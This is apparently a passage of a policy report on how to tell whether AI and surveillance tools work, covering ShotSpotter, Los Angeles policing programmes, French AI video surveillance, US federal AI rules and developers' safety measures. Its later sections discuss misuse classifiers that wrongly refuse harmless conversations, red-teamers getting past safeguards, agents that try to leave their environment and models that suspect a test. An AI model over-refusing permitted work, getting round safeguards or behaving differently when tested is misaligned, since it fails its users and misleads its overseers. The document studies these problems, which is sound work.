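ShotSpotter, one of the most scrutinized police technologies, uses microphones and software to detect gunshots, estimate where they came from and alert the police. Its maker, now called SoundThinking, took on Geolitica's customers. Chicago signed a three-year contract for ShotSpotter in August 2018. The police asked for an extension in November 2020 and the city granted it a month later, according to Fox News. The city's inspector general did not publish a review of the system until August 2021.

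The review covered 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. Police found evidence of a gun-related crime after 9.1% of them, and only 1,056 (2.1%) appeared to have led directly to an investigatory stop, according to The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime*. The official summary, Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Chicago Police Departments Use ShotSpotter Technology*, also describes a possible harm, citing evidence that some officers had come to see and treat people differently in areas with frequent alerts.

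The company claimed that its system was 97% accurate, according to Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). That figure and the 9.1% could both be right, because someone can fire a gun and leave before the police arrive, and officers may not find the casings in the dark. But the company relied on customers to report errors, so even if officers found nothing, an alert counted as correct unless the police complained. The true share of alerts caused by gunfire could be anywhere between the two figures.

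SoundThinking emphasised in its reply, *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, that the inspector general had asked for better data and had not shown the system to be worthless. It also wanted any analysis to look more closely at the alerts that led officers to evidence or to a gunshot victim. Both points are fair. An alert that saves someone from bleeding to death could justify many wasted trips. But an analysis also has to account for the other 45,620 alerts, which took officers away from other work and sometimes brought them, expecting a gunman, into contact with innocent people.

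Neither side's figures include a comparison with what would have happened without the system. Residents often call 911 when they hear shots. If 9 in every 100 alerts lead to evidence, and callers would have brought officers to 6 of those scenes anyway, the system adds 3. An evaluator would need to know how many alerts had no matching 911 call and, for the rest, how much sooner officers arrived because of the alert. Chicago's inspector general complained that police record-keeping was "obstructing a meaningful analysis of the effectiveness of the technology", according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald.

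New York's comptroller reached similar conclusions in a June 2024 audit. In the months the auditors sampled, between 8% and 20% of alerts were confirmed shootings. In June 2023, for example, officers responded to 940 alerts and confirmed 122 shootings. The comptroller advised against renewing the contract without a fuller evaluation, but the police department renewed it later that year.

Academic studies have tried to measure the system's effect:

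- **Shootings.** Doucette and colleagues (2021) compared 68 large US counties between 1999 and 2016 and found no significant effect on gun homicides. That design could easily miss a local benefit. If the sensors cover a tenth of a county's shootings and prevent a fifth of those, the county's total falls by only 2%. Piza and colleagues later used synthetic controls for the areas with sensors in Chicago and Kansas City, and they didn't find a fall in shootings either.
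- **Evidence.** Piza and colleagues did find that police collected more ballistic evidence, such as shell casings. This is a real benefit if it helps to solve crimes, but it is a step towards that outcome and not the outcome itself.
- **Response times.** Officers can reach a shooting sooner if they don't have to wait for somebody to call. However, Topper and Ferrazares found that after Chicago's police districts got ShotSpotter, officers took roughly two minutes longer to reach other urgent emergencies, probably because alerts were keeping them busy.

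There is therefore fairly good evidence that gunshot detection helps police find casings, but only weak evidence that it reduces shootings. The best argument for it may be that it saves the lives of people who have been shot, though it is less clear whether it does.

Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, had promised during his campaign to end the contract. He announced in February 2024 that the city would not renew it, and the system stopped operating that September, although a majority of the city council had voted to keep it. Both sides could cite the research. But the decision came two and a half years after the inspector general's review and followed a change of mayor, so the review alone was not enough to end the programme.

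### Three withdrawals in Los Angeles

Los Angeles ended two forecasting programmes, LASER and PredPol, without ever establishing whether they worked. Redden and colleagues include both among their detailed case studies. LASER gave people points for things such as gang membership and violent crimes, and sent officers to watch high scorers and places with a lot of gun crime.

In March 2019 the police department's inspector general reviewed both LASER and PredPol and found the data too inconsistent to show what effect either had on crime. The department had already suspended LASER's list of people in 2018, and it ended the rest of the programme in April 2019. It dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing the financial pressure of the pandemic. Campaigners had opposed both programmes for years, so money may not have been the only reason.

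Being unable to tell whether a system works is different from finding that it doesn't. The Los Angeles trial in section 4 was also inconclusive, but it made a large benefit from PredPol's kind of algorithm unlikely. The inspector general's review couldn't do even that, because nobody had kept the records it needed.

The department said it had stopped working with Flock Safety, which supplied 138 pole-mounted cameras that read number plates, because of concerns about how others might use the data. Campaigners feared that federal agencies were using it for immigration enforcement. Flock's three-year contract expired on 11 July 2026. Effectiveness had little to do with the break. The police chief still called plate readers "a very valuable investigative tool", according to *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026), and the department was negotiating a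 new agreement with Flock.

The inspector general had also tried to measure what plate readers achieved. Over two months in 2025, alerts led police to recover 337 stolen vehicles, and separate alerts about wanted vehicles led to 68 stops and 74 arrests. A police commander called the technology "a proven public safety tool". But police recover many stolen cars without plate readers, and the figures don't show how many of the 337 they would have found anyway. The figures also cover plate readers from all three of the department's suppliers, so they would be a poor guide to what the city lost when it stopped using Flock's.

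On 14 July the civilian Police Commission approved the inspector general's recommendations, including one to sign no new plate-reader contracts until the city had gathered more public input and reassessed its suppliers. *LA Council to Review New Police License Plate Camera Contracts* (2026) reports that in September the commission approved a ten-year, $235 million contract with Axon that includes more than 1,600 plate-reading cameras for patrol cars. Officials said they had strengthened the rules on keeping and sharing data.

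The commission also approved a free three-month pilot of Axon cameras on streetlights. In October, city councillors who wanted more safeguards tried to send the pilot back. They got a majority of 9 to 6 but needed ten votes (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*). Los Angeles had stopped using one supplier's cameras but was expanding its use of plate readers.

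By the ACLU's count, more than 55 localities ended contracts with Flock within a year because of concern about federal immigration officials' access to the data (Curl, 2026, *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*). These may well have been good decisions, since a city can reasonably reject a tool that catches car thieves if using it means losing control of its residents' location data. But it would be wrong to count them as 55 cases where plate readers failed to solve crimes.

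### What keeps weak systems running

Without a baseline to compare a system against, the default outcome tends to stand. Inspectors general in Los Angeles and Chicago could not establish from the available records that LASER and ShotSpotter, respectively, had a benefit. Los Angeles ended LASER within about a month of the review, while Chicago kept ShotSpotter for three more years. Chicago's inspector general's office argued that if the police want to keep investing in such technology, they "should be able to demonstrate the benefit" (WTTW News' *ShotSpotter Alerts ‘Rarely’ Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime*). Under that rule, poor records would count against a system, so departments would have more reason to improve them.

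Money already spent can also make officials reluctant to stop. If a city has spent $9 million on a system and keeping it for another year would cost $1 million, the city should ask only whether next year's benefits are worth $1 million, because the $9 million is gone either way. An official who approved the original purchase may find that hard, because stopping looks like an admission of waste. Amsterdam did stop Smart Check after spending about half a million euros, but it had not yet rolled the system out.

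Large contracts make it harder to ask whether each product in them works. The Los Angeles deal with Axon combines plate readers with body cameras, Tasers, cloud storage and Draft One, which the department plans to introduce from January 2027. If Draft One saves officers no time, dropping it may still save the city little or no money, so the department could keep it for years without anyone having to argue that it is worth the price.

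A tool is harder to withdraw once staff and other systems depend on it. Johnson and colleagues found that a standalone chatbot was much easier to abandon than an algorithm embedded in a bureaucracy. When courts ruled against algorithms that decided people's eligibility for care, officials had to quickly create a new process, which could mean training people to do the assessments again. The longer a tool has been in use, the fewer staff will remember how to work without it. This dependence is a reason to plan early for withdrawal, though officials can also use it as an excuse to keep a harmful tool.

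Often nobody is responsible for deciding whether to start or keep using an AI system. Most practitioners who answered Chappidi and Singh's survey described no particular process for deciding whether to go ahead with one. One warned a client that a model might make things up, but the client wanted an AI product first. Officials may not consider whether to keep a system until money runs out or a contract ends. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, for instance, ended just after the federal grants that had paid for it.

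### What a sound withdrawal includes

Officials who switch off a system still have to make the decisions it used to inform. They need a fallback procedure with trained staff and a budget, ideally prepared before rollout. They should also check how well the fallback performs, because human judgement isn't automatically safer, as Amsterdam's analysis of its own caseworkers showed.

A system's scores and data can remain after the software is withdrawn. An old risk score in a police database can still affect how an officer treats someone, which is why Chicago's inspector general wanted the Strategic Subject List's scores removed. A good exit plan lists every place where staff or other agencies have stored the system's outputs, sets a date for deleting them, and requires the supplier to return or delete the data it holds. Some records must be kept, because people whom the system harmed may need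 them for an appeal, and evaluators may need them to find out what it did. A restricted archive that front-line staff can't search would serve both purposes.

Redress is the part that organisations most often neglect. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where an owner abandoned a system after using it, nobody reconsidered the decisions it had influenced. Employers did not look again at rejected CVs, for example. There were exceptions:

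| System | What its owner did about past decisions |
|---|---|
| UK exam grades | Exam boards withdrew the algorithm's grades and used teachers' assessments |
| Idaho home care | A settlement restored the original budgets of people whose care the algorithm had cut |
| Dutch benefit fraud detection | The government paid €30,000 to each falsely accused family |
| Arkansas home care | The state paid $460,000 to three people who sued, while hundreds of others got nothing |

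The Arkansas settlement shows why redress shouldn't depend on who sues. An agency that knows whose care its algorithm cut can contact all of those people, explain what happened and offer a new assessment. The supplier of the Arkansas algorithm paid nothing towards the settlement, so it had less reason to prevent the same harm elsewhere. Buyers could give suppliers more reason by using contracts that make them share the liability.

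Withdrawn systems also tend to come back. Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases from their count because the owner had only paused the system, moved it to another city or changed one feature. PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, kept selling its forecasts to dozens of other US cities after some had dropped it. Bringing a system back can make sense if it has improved. Organisations should record why they stopped using a system and what evidence would justify trying it again, and publish both so that other buyers can use them.

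Withdrawing a system can produce some of the missing evidence about whether it works. ShotSpotter covered 12 of Chicago's police districts, and the city could have switched it off in six of them, chosen at random, a few months before the others. With so few districts, the city would have detected only a very large effect on shootings. But police answer thousands of emergency calls, so the city might have learned whether response times improved without the alerts and whether officers found fewer casings.

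## Do expiry dates in law lead to a real decision?

Most permissions to use an AI system have no end date, so critics have to persuade officials to stop it. A sunset clause puts the burden of proof on the other side, because anyone who wants to keep the system has to get its permission renewed. Other rules with a date attached can look similar but have a different default:

| Rule | What happens if nobody acts by the date | Who has to make the case |
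|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Permission to use the system ends | People who want to keep it |
| Review clause | Somebody writes a report, and use continues | People who want to stop it |
| Moratorium | The ban ends and use can begin | People who want to keep it out |
| Pilot | It depends on the contract or law behind the pilot | Often nobody in particular |

The default matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a city has 100 AI tools, of which 50 are useful and 50 are useless. Evaluations correctly identify 20 of each kind and are inconclusive for the other 60. With a review clause, a city that stops only the tools it knows are useless will keep 30 useless ones. With a sunset clause, a city that renews only the tools it knows are useful will get rid of all 50 useless ones but will also lose 30 useful ones. When a tool intrudes on people's lives, losing a useful one for a while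 is often a smaller mistake than keeping a useless one, which is a good reason to attach sunset clauses to surveillance.

The city could also put off the choice by extending a tool's trial. French lawmakers have voted three times to extend a trial of AI video surveillance.

### France's Olympic experiment

A law of 19 May 2023, passed before the 2024 Paris Olympics, allowed police forces and transport operators to run AI software on live camera images until 31 March 2025. They could use it only around large sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A government decree listed eight things the software could look for, such as abandoned objects, weapons and people entering closed areas. The law banned facial recognition, and no alert could by itself justify a decision about a person.

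The law also required an evaluation three months before the experiment ended. The government set up a committee with an independent chair, 13 independent members and 10 representatives of the police, transport operators and other services involved. The independent members included four members of Parliament and specialists in data protection, technology and civil liberties.

Four organisations took part: the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes. They used the software 47 times at about 30 events, at a total cost of about €0.9 million. The Comité d’évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025) found that it worked much better for some purposes than for others:

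| What the software looked for | Committee's verdict | What went right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People or vehicles in closed areas or going the wrong way | Generally satisfactory | One step in the wrong direction could trigger an alert, though so could shadows and branches |
| Too many people in one place | Generally satisfactory | It sometimes struggled to count people who stood close together |
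| Sudden crowd movements | Uncertain | There were very few alerts, and people walking calmly in the same direction could cause one |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven | It mistook benches, puddles and seated people for luggage |
| Firearms (Cannes only) | Uneven | It missed some police officers' guns at first, and later confused pushchairs with weapons |
| Fires | Very poor | It mistook headlights and illuminated signs for flames |
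| People on the ground after a fall | Very poor | In Cannes it mistook the pavement for a person |

The operators' own counts show the same pattern:

| Operator and period | Target | Alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 42 (10%) |
| | Wrong direction | 21 | 0 |
| | Fires | 7 | 3 |
| | Crowd movements | 2 | 0 |
| RATP, Olympics | Closed areas | 1,546 | 324 (21%) |
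| | Abandoned objects | 193 | 151 (78%) |
| | Crowd density | 346 | 41 (12%) |
| SNCF, six events | Closed areas | 893 | 233 (26%) |
| | Abandoned objects | 629 | 423 (67%) |
| Cannes, film festival | All types | 37,194 | Not counted |

Even correct alerts were rarely useful. During the Olympics, RATP got 2,085 alerts and considered 14 of them operationally relevant. Many alerts about closed areas were set off by staff who were allowed to be there. Over the same period, SNCF got 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which 102 were technically correct. Of those, 81 were for cleaning and maintenance equipment, which left 21 worth checking.

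In Cannes, the software raised about two alerts a minute, day and night, for the 13 days of the film festival. One police officer per shift handled them. Officers got through 25,639 alerts, none of which required anyone to go to the scene. By the time of the Christmas market, better settings and camera positions had reduced the false alarms. Officers there responded to an alert at the funfair and found a blunt katana that somebody had won at a stall.

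The Paris police attributed one intervention on the ground to the software, SNCF attributed seven, mostly for people in closed areas, and RATP reported only "a few". The committee argued that the number of interventions understates the benefit, because an operator who checks an alert and finds nothing wrong has still helped to prevent incidents. That may be true, but by this standard almost any alert could count as a benefit.

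### Three votes to extend

The committee said that whether to abandon the experiment, extend it or make it permanent was a political choice outside its remit. It also said the experiment was too narrow to support a general conclusion about AI video surveillance. It found no breach of the law's limits on the technology, but warned that people might get used to this kind of surveillance.

The Senate's law committee reached a similar view the next month. Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), in *Rapport d'information*, wrote that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. They recommended an extension with changes, including a clearer evaluation, partly because all four users wanted to keep the software or at least continue the trial. The users' support is weak evidence that the software worked, because users can overrate a tool, as many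 of Manchester's officers seem to have done with Draft One.

A strict sunset clause would have ended permission for a system that nobody could show to be worthwhile. Parliament instead voted to extend the permission, through an amendment to a bill on transport security. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck the extension down for a reason unrelated to how well the software worked. The Council found that the amendment had no link, even an indirect one, to the rest of the bill, according to a later submission to the Council by La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the technology.

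The original permission had already expired by then. The experiment had no legal basis for almost a year, until Parliament revived it in its law on the 2030 Winter Olympics, dated 20 March 2026. The new end date is 31 December 2027.

The next extension followed quickly. By May 2026 senators were debating a public order bill, RIPOST, and the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) lists an article to prolong and widen the experiment. The article later dropped out of the bill, but the government restored it with the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), dated 2 July. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, from the Green group, tried to keep the 2027 date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown the software to be effective. They failed, as did Socialist deputies who tried the same.

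The text agreed by a joint committee of both houses on 21 July, published in the Assemblée nationale's *Réponses immédiates aux phénomènes troublant l’ordre public, la sécurité et la tranquillité* (2026), sets the end date at 31 December 2030. It also allows the software in and around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister decides which places are on the list. The length of each authorisation depends on the place:

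- For events, it lasts up to one month and is renewable.
- For places exposed because of exceptional circumstances, it lasts up to three months and is renewable.
- For permanently exposed places, it lasts as long as the permit for the ordinary cameras there.

The Constitutional Council upheld almost all of the law, including the extension to 2030, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The group warns that renewable three-month authorisations could make the surveillance almost permanent. The rule for permanently exposed places is a stronger example of this, because the authorisation for the software there may not need renewal until the one for the cameras does.

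### Was the trial too short?

Supporters of the extensions can reasonably say that the first trial was too short and too small. The experiment was supposed to last about 22 months, but the government did not issue the necessary decrees until October 2023, and the first test was in March 2024. The committee adopted its evaluation plan on 25 July 2024, the day before the Olympic opening ceremony. It had about nine months, and the government had already chosen the suppliers before the committee started. Three of the four users tested the same company's software.

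The Olympics were also a poor time to test whether the software helped, because there were so many police, soldiers, transport staff and volunteers at the venues that it had little to add. At one stadium, the police pointed an AI camera at a side entrance that officers were already guarding. The committee saw a real operational benefit from the police's Olympic tests mainly at Vaires-sur-Marne, where the software monitored a large uninhabited island with no permanent patrols.

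Starting the clock later would have helped. Another experiment in the RIPOST text, with body cameras for private security guards, runs for three years from the date its decree takes effect, so delays in writing the rules don't shorten the trial. Its evaluation is due six months before the end, which gives Parliament twice as long to consider the results.

But more time would not have fixed the biggest gap in the evidence, which is that hardly anyone checked what the software missed. Two measures are needed to judge a detector:

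precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts

recall = correct alerts ÷ all real events

Of RATP's 1,546 alerts for people entering closed areas, 1,222 were correct, a precision of 79%. The software's recall, the share of actual entries it caught, is unknown. If there were 1,500 entries, it caught 81% of them, and if there were 5,000, it caught 24%. RATP also set the threshold for crowd movements so high that the software raised no alerts for them during the Olympics. That setting produced no false alarms, but it would also make the software miss most of the movements it is supposed to detect.

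The committee repeatedly asked operators to check samples of footage for missed events, but they rarely did. It also wanted staff to stage incidents, such as leaving a bag on a platform, and was still wishing for this in its final report. A small test that one team could run in a few days would have been informative. If staff had left 100 bags in different places and the software had found 80, the 95% interval for its recall would have been about 71% to 87%.

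### What a better design would have included

The evaluation also had no comparison group. RATP could probably have created one, because it ran the software on up to 300 of 830 cameras at a time and changed the selection every two or three days. It could have chosen twice as many suitable cameras each time and switched the software on for a random half. Reviewers could then have watched samples of footage from both halves to see how many incidents staff noticed and how quickly they responded. RATP said it had halved its response time after an alert, but without a comparison it is hard to know how much of that came from the software.

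No trial of this size could show whether the law achieves its main purpose, preventing terrorism and serious harm, because such events are too rare. Extending the trial to 2030 won't change that. Evaluators have to rely on indirect measures, such as recall and response times, and lawmakers have to decide beforehand how much improvement in those would justify the surveillance.

French lawmakers made no such decision. The evaluation plan listed indicators such as false alerts and interventions, but the law set no level that the software had to reach. The law could have said, for example, that permission to look for abandoned objects would lapse unless the software found at least 70% of staged bags and at least half of its alerts were correct. Those figures are illustrative, and a railway might accept more false alarms than a town with one officer at the screen. But any such threshold would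 have made it much harder to use "too limited to justify either" as grounds for an extension.

Parliament could also have treated each use separately. The case for continuing to test alerts about people on railway tracks is plausible, but the case for fires and falls is much weaker. The RIPOST article extends the whole experiment and leaves it to the government to drop uses that don't work.

### Has expiry become a formality?

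Renaissance Numérique (2023), a French think tank, called the AI video surveillance scheme a "pseudo-experiment" before it began. La Quadrature du Net describes a strategy of small steps, in which each temporary extension makes the technology more familiar and harder to oppose. Before the experiment started, some members of Parliament had proposed allowing the technology generally.

The 2026 extension supports this view more than the earlier ones do. After the first trial, extending it to collect better evidence was defensible. But senators were debating the RIPOST extension two months after the previous one became law and about 19 months before that one was due to expire, so there had been little time to learn anything new. The RIPOST article widens where the software can be used but adds no performance threshold or comparison group. It also changes 2027 to 2030 in the paragraph on the evaluation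 report, which seems to postpone the next report by three years.

Still, the sunset clause did have some effect. It forced the government to return to Parliament, gave opponents a date around which to argue their case, and led to the publication of figures on false alerts that few police forces would have volunteered. It also stopped the experiment for almost a year when the first attempt at an extension failed. But a drafting mistake caused that lapse, and would have done so however well the software worked, so the lapse is not evidence that Parliament would stop the use of software because it performed badly.

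Lawmakers could make further extensions harder without banning them. They could allow one extension for inconclusive results, provided the next trial fixes the faults of the first, and bar wider use until it has. A future parliament could repeal this rule, but it would have to do so openly.

### The US deadline for high-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-21, gave US federal agencies 365 days to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies must safely stop any use of AI that does not meet the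 requirements.

Agencies can avoid the deadline in several ways. The rules exempt pilots of limited scale and duration, without defining either. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must recertify the waiver each year. An agency can also decide that a tool isn't high-impact after all. The minimum practices don't apply to intelligence agencies.

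M-25-21 is therefore stricter than the French law about what an agency must do, but much less strict about who checks that it was done. Each agency judges its own compliance, and the independent reviewer of an impact assessment can be a colleague who did not work on the tool. The assessment must compare the tool's expected benefit with existing processes, which is useful, but a qualitative analysis is enough. An agency could complete every step for a tool that improves nothing and keep using it indefinitely. The memo's one true sunset clause applies only to the council of chief AI officers, which ends after five years unless the budget office's director renews it.

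The deadline arrived on 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when the news outlet asked 28 agencies about it:

| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or stopped any use that fell short, and listed one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
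| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, though its inventory showed an unfinished monitoring plan and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one pilot, and gave no information on appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and had one deployed use that did not yet meet all the requirements |
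| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact |
| Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no updated inventory and did not respond |

The deadline seems to have made some agencies stop or pull back tools, which is more than many reviews achieve. At Veterans Affairs, this affected 4 of 94 uses. Outsiders can't tell whether the other 90 were good tools or just had complete paperwork. Reclassification is also hard to judge. A general office assistant like Copilot may not be the basis for important decisions, but an agency that changes a label just before a deadline has an obvious incentive to say so.

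Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, which may explain some of the delay. It was also using one of the most controversial tools, Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a database. Under M-25-21, the department could miss the deadline for publishing its safeguards without automatically losing permission to use the app, whereas a sunset clause would have required a renewal to keep using it after 3 April.

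## What shows that AI safety measures work once in use?

By April 2026 US agencies had to put safeguards on their high-impact AI, but they did not have to show that the safeguards prevented any harm. There is also little evidence that the filters, monitors and pauses developers apply to their own models prevent harm. Developers usually publish a test score, such as the share of dangerous requests a filter blocks, but the public needs to know how much harm the filter prevents and how many legitimate users it obstructs.

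The block rate is only one part of the calculation:

harm prevented = dangerous requests × share blocked × share of those blocked that would otherwise have ended in harm

Suppose people send a model 1,000 dangerous requests a year and its filter blocks 90% of them. If 1 in 100 of the blocked requests would have led to harm, the filter prevents nine harms a year. A developer can measure the block rate fairly quickly, but the share of blocked requests that would have led to harm is much harder to estimate because it is a counterfactual.

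### Blocked attacks and refused customers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures on its misuse classifiers. These are separate models that check users' requests and Claude's answers, and stop exchanges about subjects such as biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Claude on 10,000 machine-written attacks. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. A newer version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

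That is a big improvement, but even a very low rate of false refusals affects many people when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10 million conversations are dangerous and the classifiers stop 95 of them. They would also stop about 38,000 harmless conversations at the 2025 rate, or about 5,000 at the newer rate. Even at the newer rate, 98% of the conversations they stopped would be harmless. That may be acceptable if one of the 95 dangerous conversations could have led to a deadly outbreak.

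False refusals would affect some users much more than others. Suppose a filter wrongly refused 0.05% of all conversations. If biology made up 1% of conversations and all the false refusals fell there, biologists would have one conversation in 20 wrongly refused. An average across all traffic would hide this, so developers should also publish false-refusal rates for the professions most likely to trigger a filter.

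OpenAI's detector for AI-written text, a safety measure released in January 2023, performed poorly in the company's own test. It flagged 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If a teacher ran it on 100 essays, 20 of them by AI, it would flag about five of the AI essays and seven of the human-written ones. OpenAI published both rates at launch, so users could have made this estimate before relying on the tool. The company withdrew the detector that July because of its low accuracy.

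### Moonshot's missing training data

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it and run it. Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. It then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts, on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

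| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Hacking ability more than doubled between K3 and the released K3.1 Pro, but only because Moonshot also gave the new model much more training, so comparing the two would not show the effect of the cuts. Comparing K3.1 Pro with the version without the cuts suggests that they lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points.

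Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, welcomes this as a rare with-and-without comparison but considers the effect smaller than Moonshot suggests. An open model that solves 81% of such tasks is still a capable hacking tool. The test gave the model three attempts at each task. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would need only five attempts to beat the uncut version's three-attempt score. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the model may never solve some of them, but an attacker may be able to recover part of the 9.5 points with a few more attempts.

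The effect on actual attacks also depends on which other models attackers can download. By Moonshot's figures, DeepSeek's open model already scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro. If attackers choose the better of the two, the cuts lowered the best score available to them from 90.5% to 85.7%, about half the drop in K3.1 Pro's own score. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid advancing what open models can do, and on these figures it succeeded.

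The cuts may also have made the model less useful to legitimate users. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams looking for flaws in old code, and those teams need some of the same skills as attackers. To show how much was lost, the company could publish how well both versions find and repair flaws. Outsiders have been able to test the released model since its weights came out in November, but they can't repeat the comparison without the uncut version. If the cuts prove too small, Moonshot can't recall the copies already downloaded.

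### How much time a pause buys

The length of a pause is easy to report. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said Anthropic would also, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

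The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how far such measures would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's results, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to make further estimates:

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
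|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

On this estimate, a six-week delay sets the company back by about 6% of that time, because its other research continues and it can make up most of what it loses. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model, although researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

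These figures come from a simulation, and nobody can observe when the same capabilities would have arrived without the delay. Lifland reports medians from wide distributions, and thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly low. The two analyses also share a model, so their similar results for waiting periods don't confirm each other. The AI Futures Project wants AI research paused as soon as possible, which might bias it toward finding smaller steps inadequate. But it also called the 14-day wait "non-negligible", and the reasoning about research continuing is easy to follow.

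Amodei said the training delay had a different purpose, which was to improve security and alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend). A six-week delay could be very useful if staff use it to fix a serious security flaw, even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days. To evaluate that benefit, Anthropic could list in advance the work it plans to finish before training starts, then report what it finished and how the work changed test results.

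### When nothing has gone wrong yet

The harms that worry developers most are rare, so a safety measure can have a perfect record and still be inadequate. If a system fails at rate p, and each use is independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

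After 3,000 test runs without a failure, an AI agent could still fail as often as once in every 1,000 runs. If customers started a million runs a day, that could mean 1,000 failures a day. A company would need about 3 million test runs without a failure to be confident that the rate was below one in a million. A single failure in n test runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

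Showing that a safety measure reduces harm takes actual harms to count. Suppose evaluators expect λ harmful events in a comparison group and half as many in an equally large group with the measure. The difference is λ/2, and its standard error is √(λ + λ/2). For an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% significance test, the difference has to be 2.8 standard errors:

λ/2 = 2.8 × √(1.5λ), so λ = 6 × 2.8² ≈ 47

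If a harm affects one user in 100,000 each year, a trial would need 4.7 million users in each group for a year to detect a halving of that rate. A large chatbot company could run such a trial on fraud, for example. Smaller effects require much larger trials, and detecting a 20% reduction takes about 350 expected events.

Evaluators cannot wait for mass-casualty attacks to find out whether a safety measure prevents them, so they have to study earlier steps, such as whether a novice with an AI model can complete part of the laboratory work, or whether an agent tries to leave the environment it runs in. These steps happen more often than attacks, but reducing them is evidence of safety only if they lead towards the harm.

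### Attackers look for exceptions

The 3/n rule assumes that the tested uses are a fair sample of later ones. This is reasonable for accidental faults in ordinary use, but people who want to misuse a model look for requests that the tests did not cover. Once one of them finds a reliable way past a filter and shares it, failures are no longer independent. The filter might then go from stopping nearly every attack to stopping hardly any, without a change to the software.

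In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack its classifiers. By the company's count, 339 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the model, and four of them got past all eight levels of the challenge. That is a tiny failure rate per message, but an attacker needs only one method that works, so the share of messages blocked is a poor measure of protection against the most skilled participants.

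A more useful measure of protection against attackers is how much effort they need to succeed. The UK government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the time its expert testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested remained vulnerable. A delay of several hours could deter a casual user, but it would hardly stop a determined group, and it no longer helps once an expert publishes a working method.

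Measurements of how long a safeguard withstands attack go out of date as attackers improve and get better AI models to help them. A developer would need to repeat the exercise with new testers and give them enough time for some to succeed. If ten testers all give up after an hour, the result shows only that the safeguard lasts at least an hour against people like them.

### Models that suspect a test

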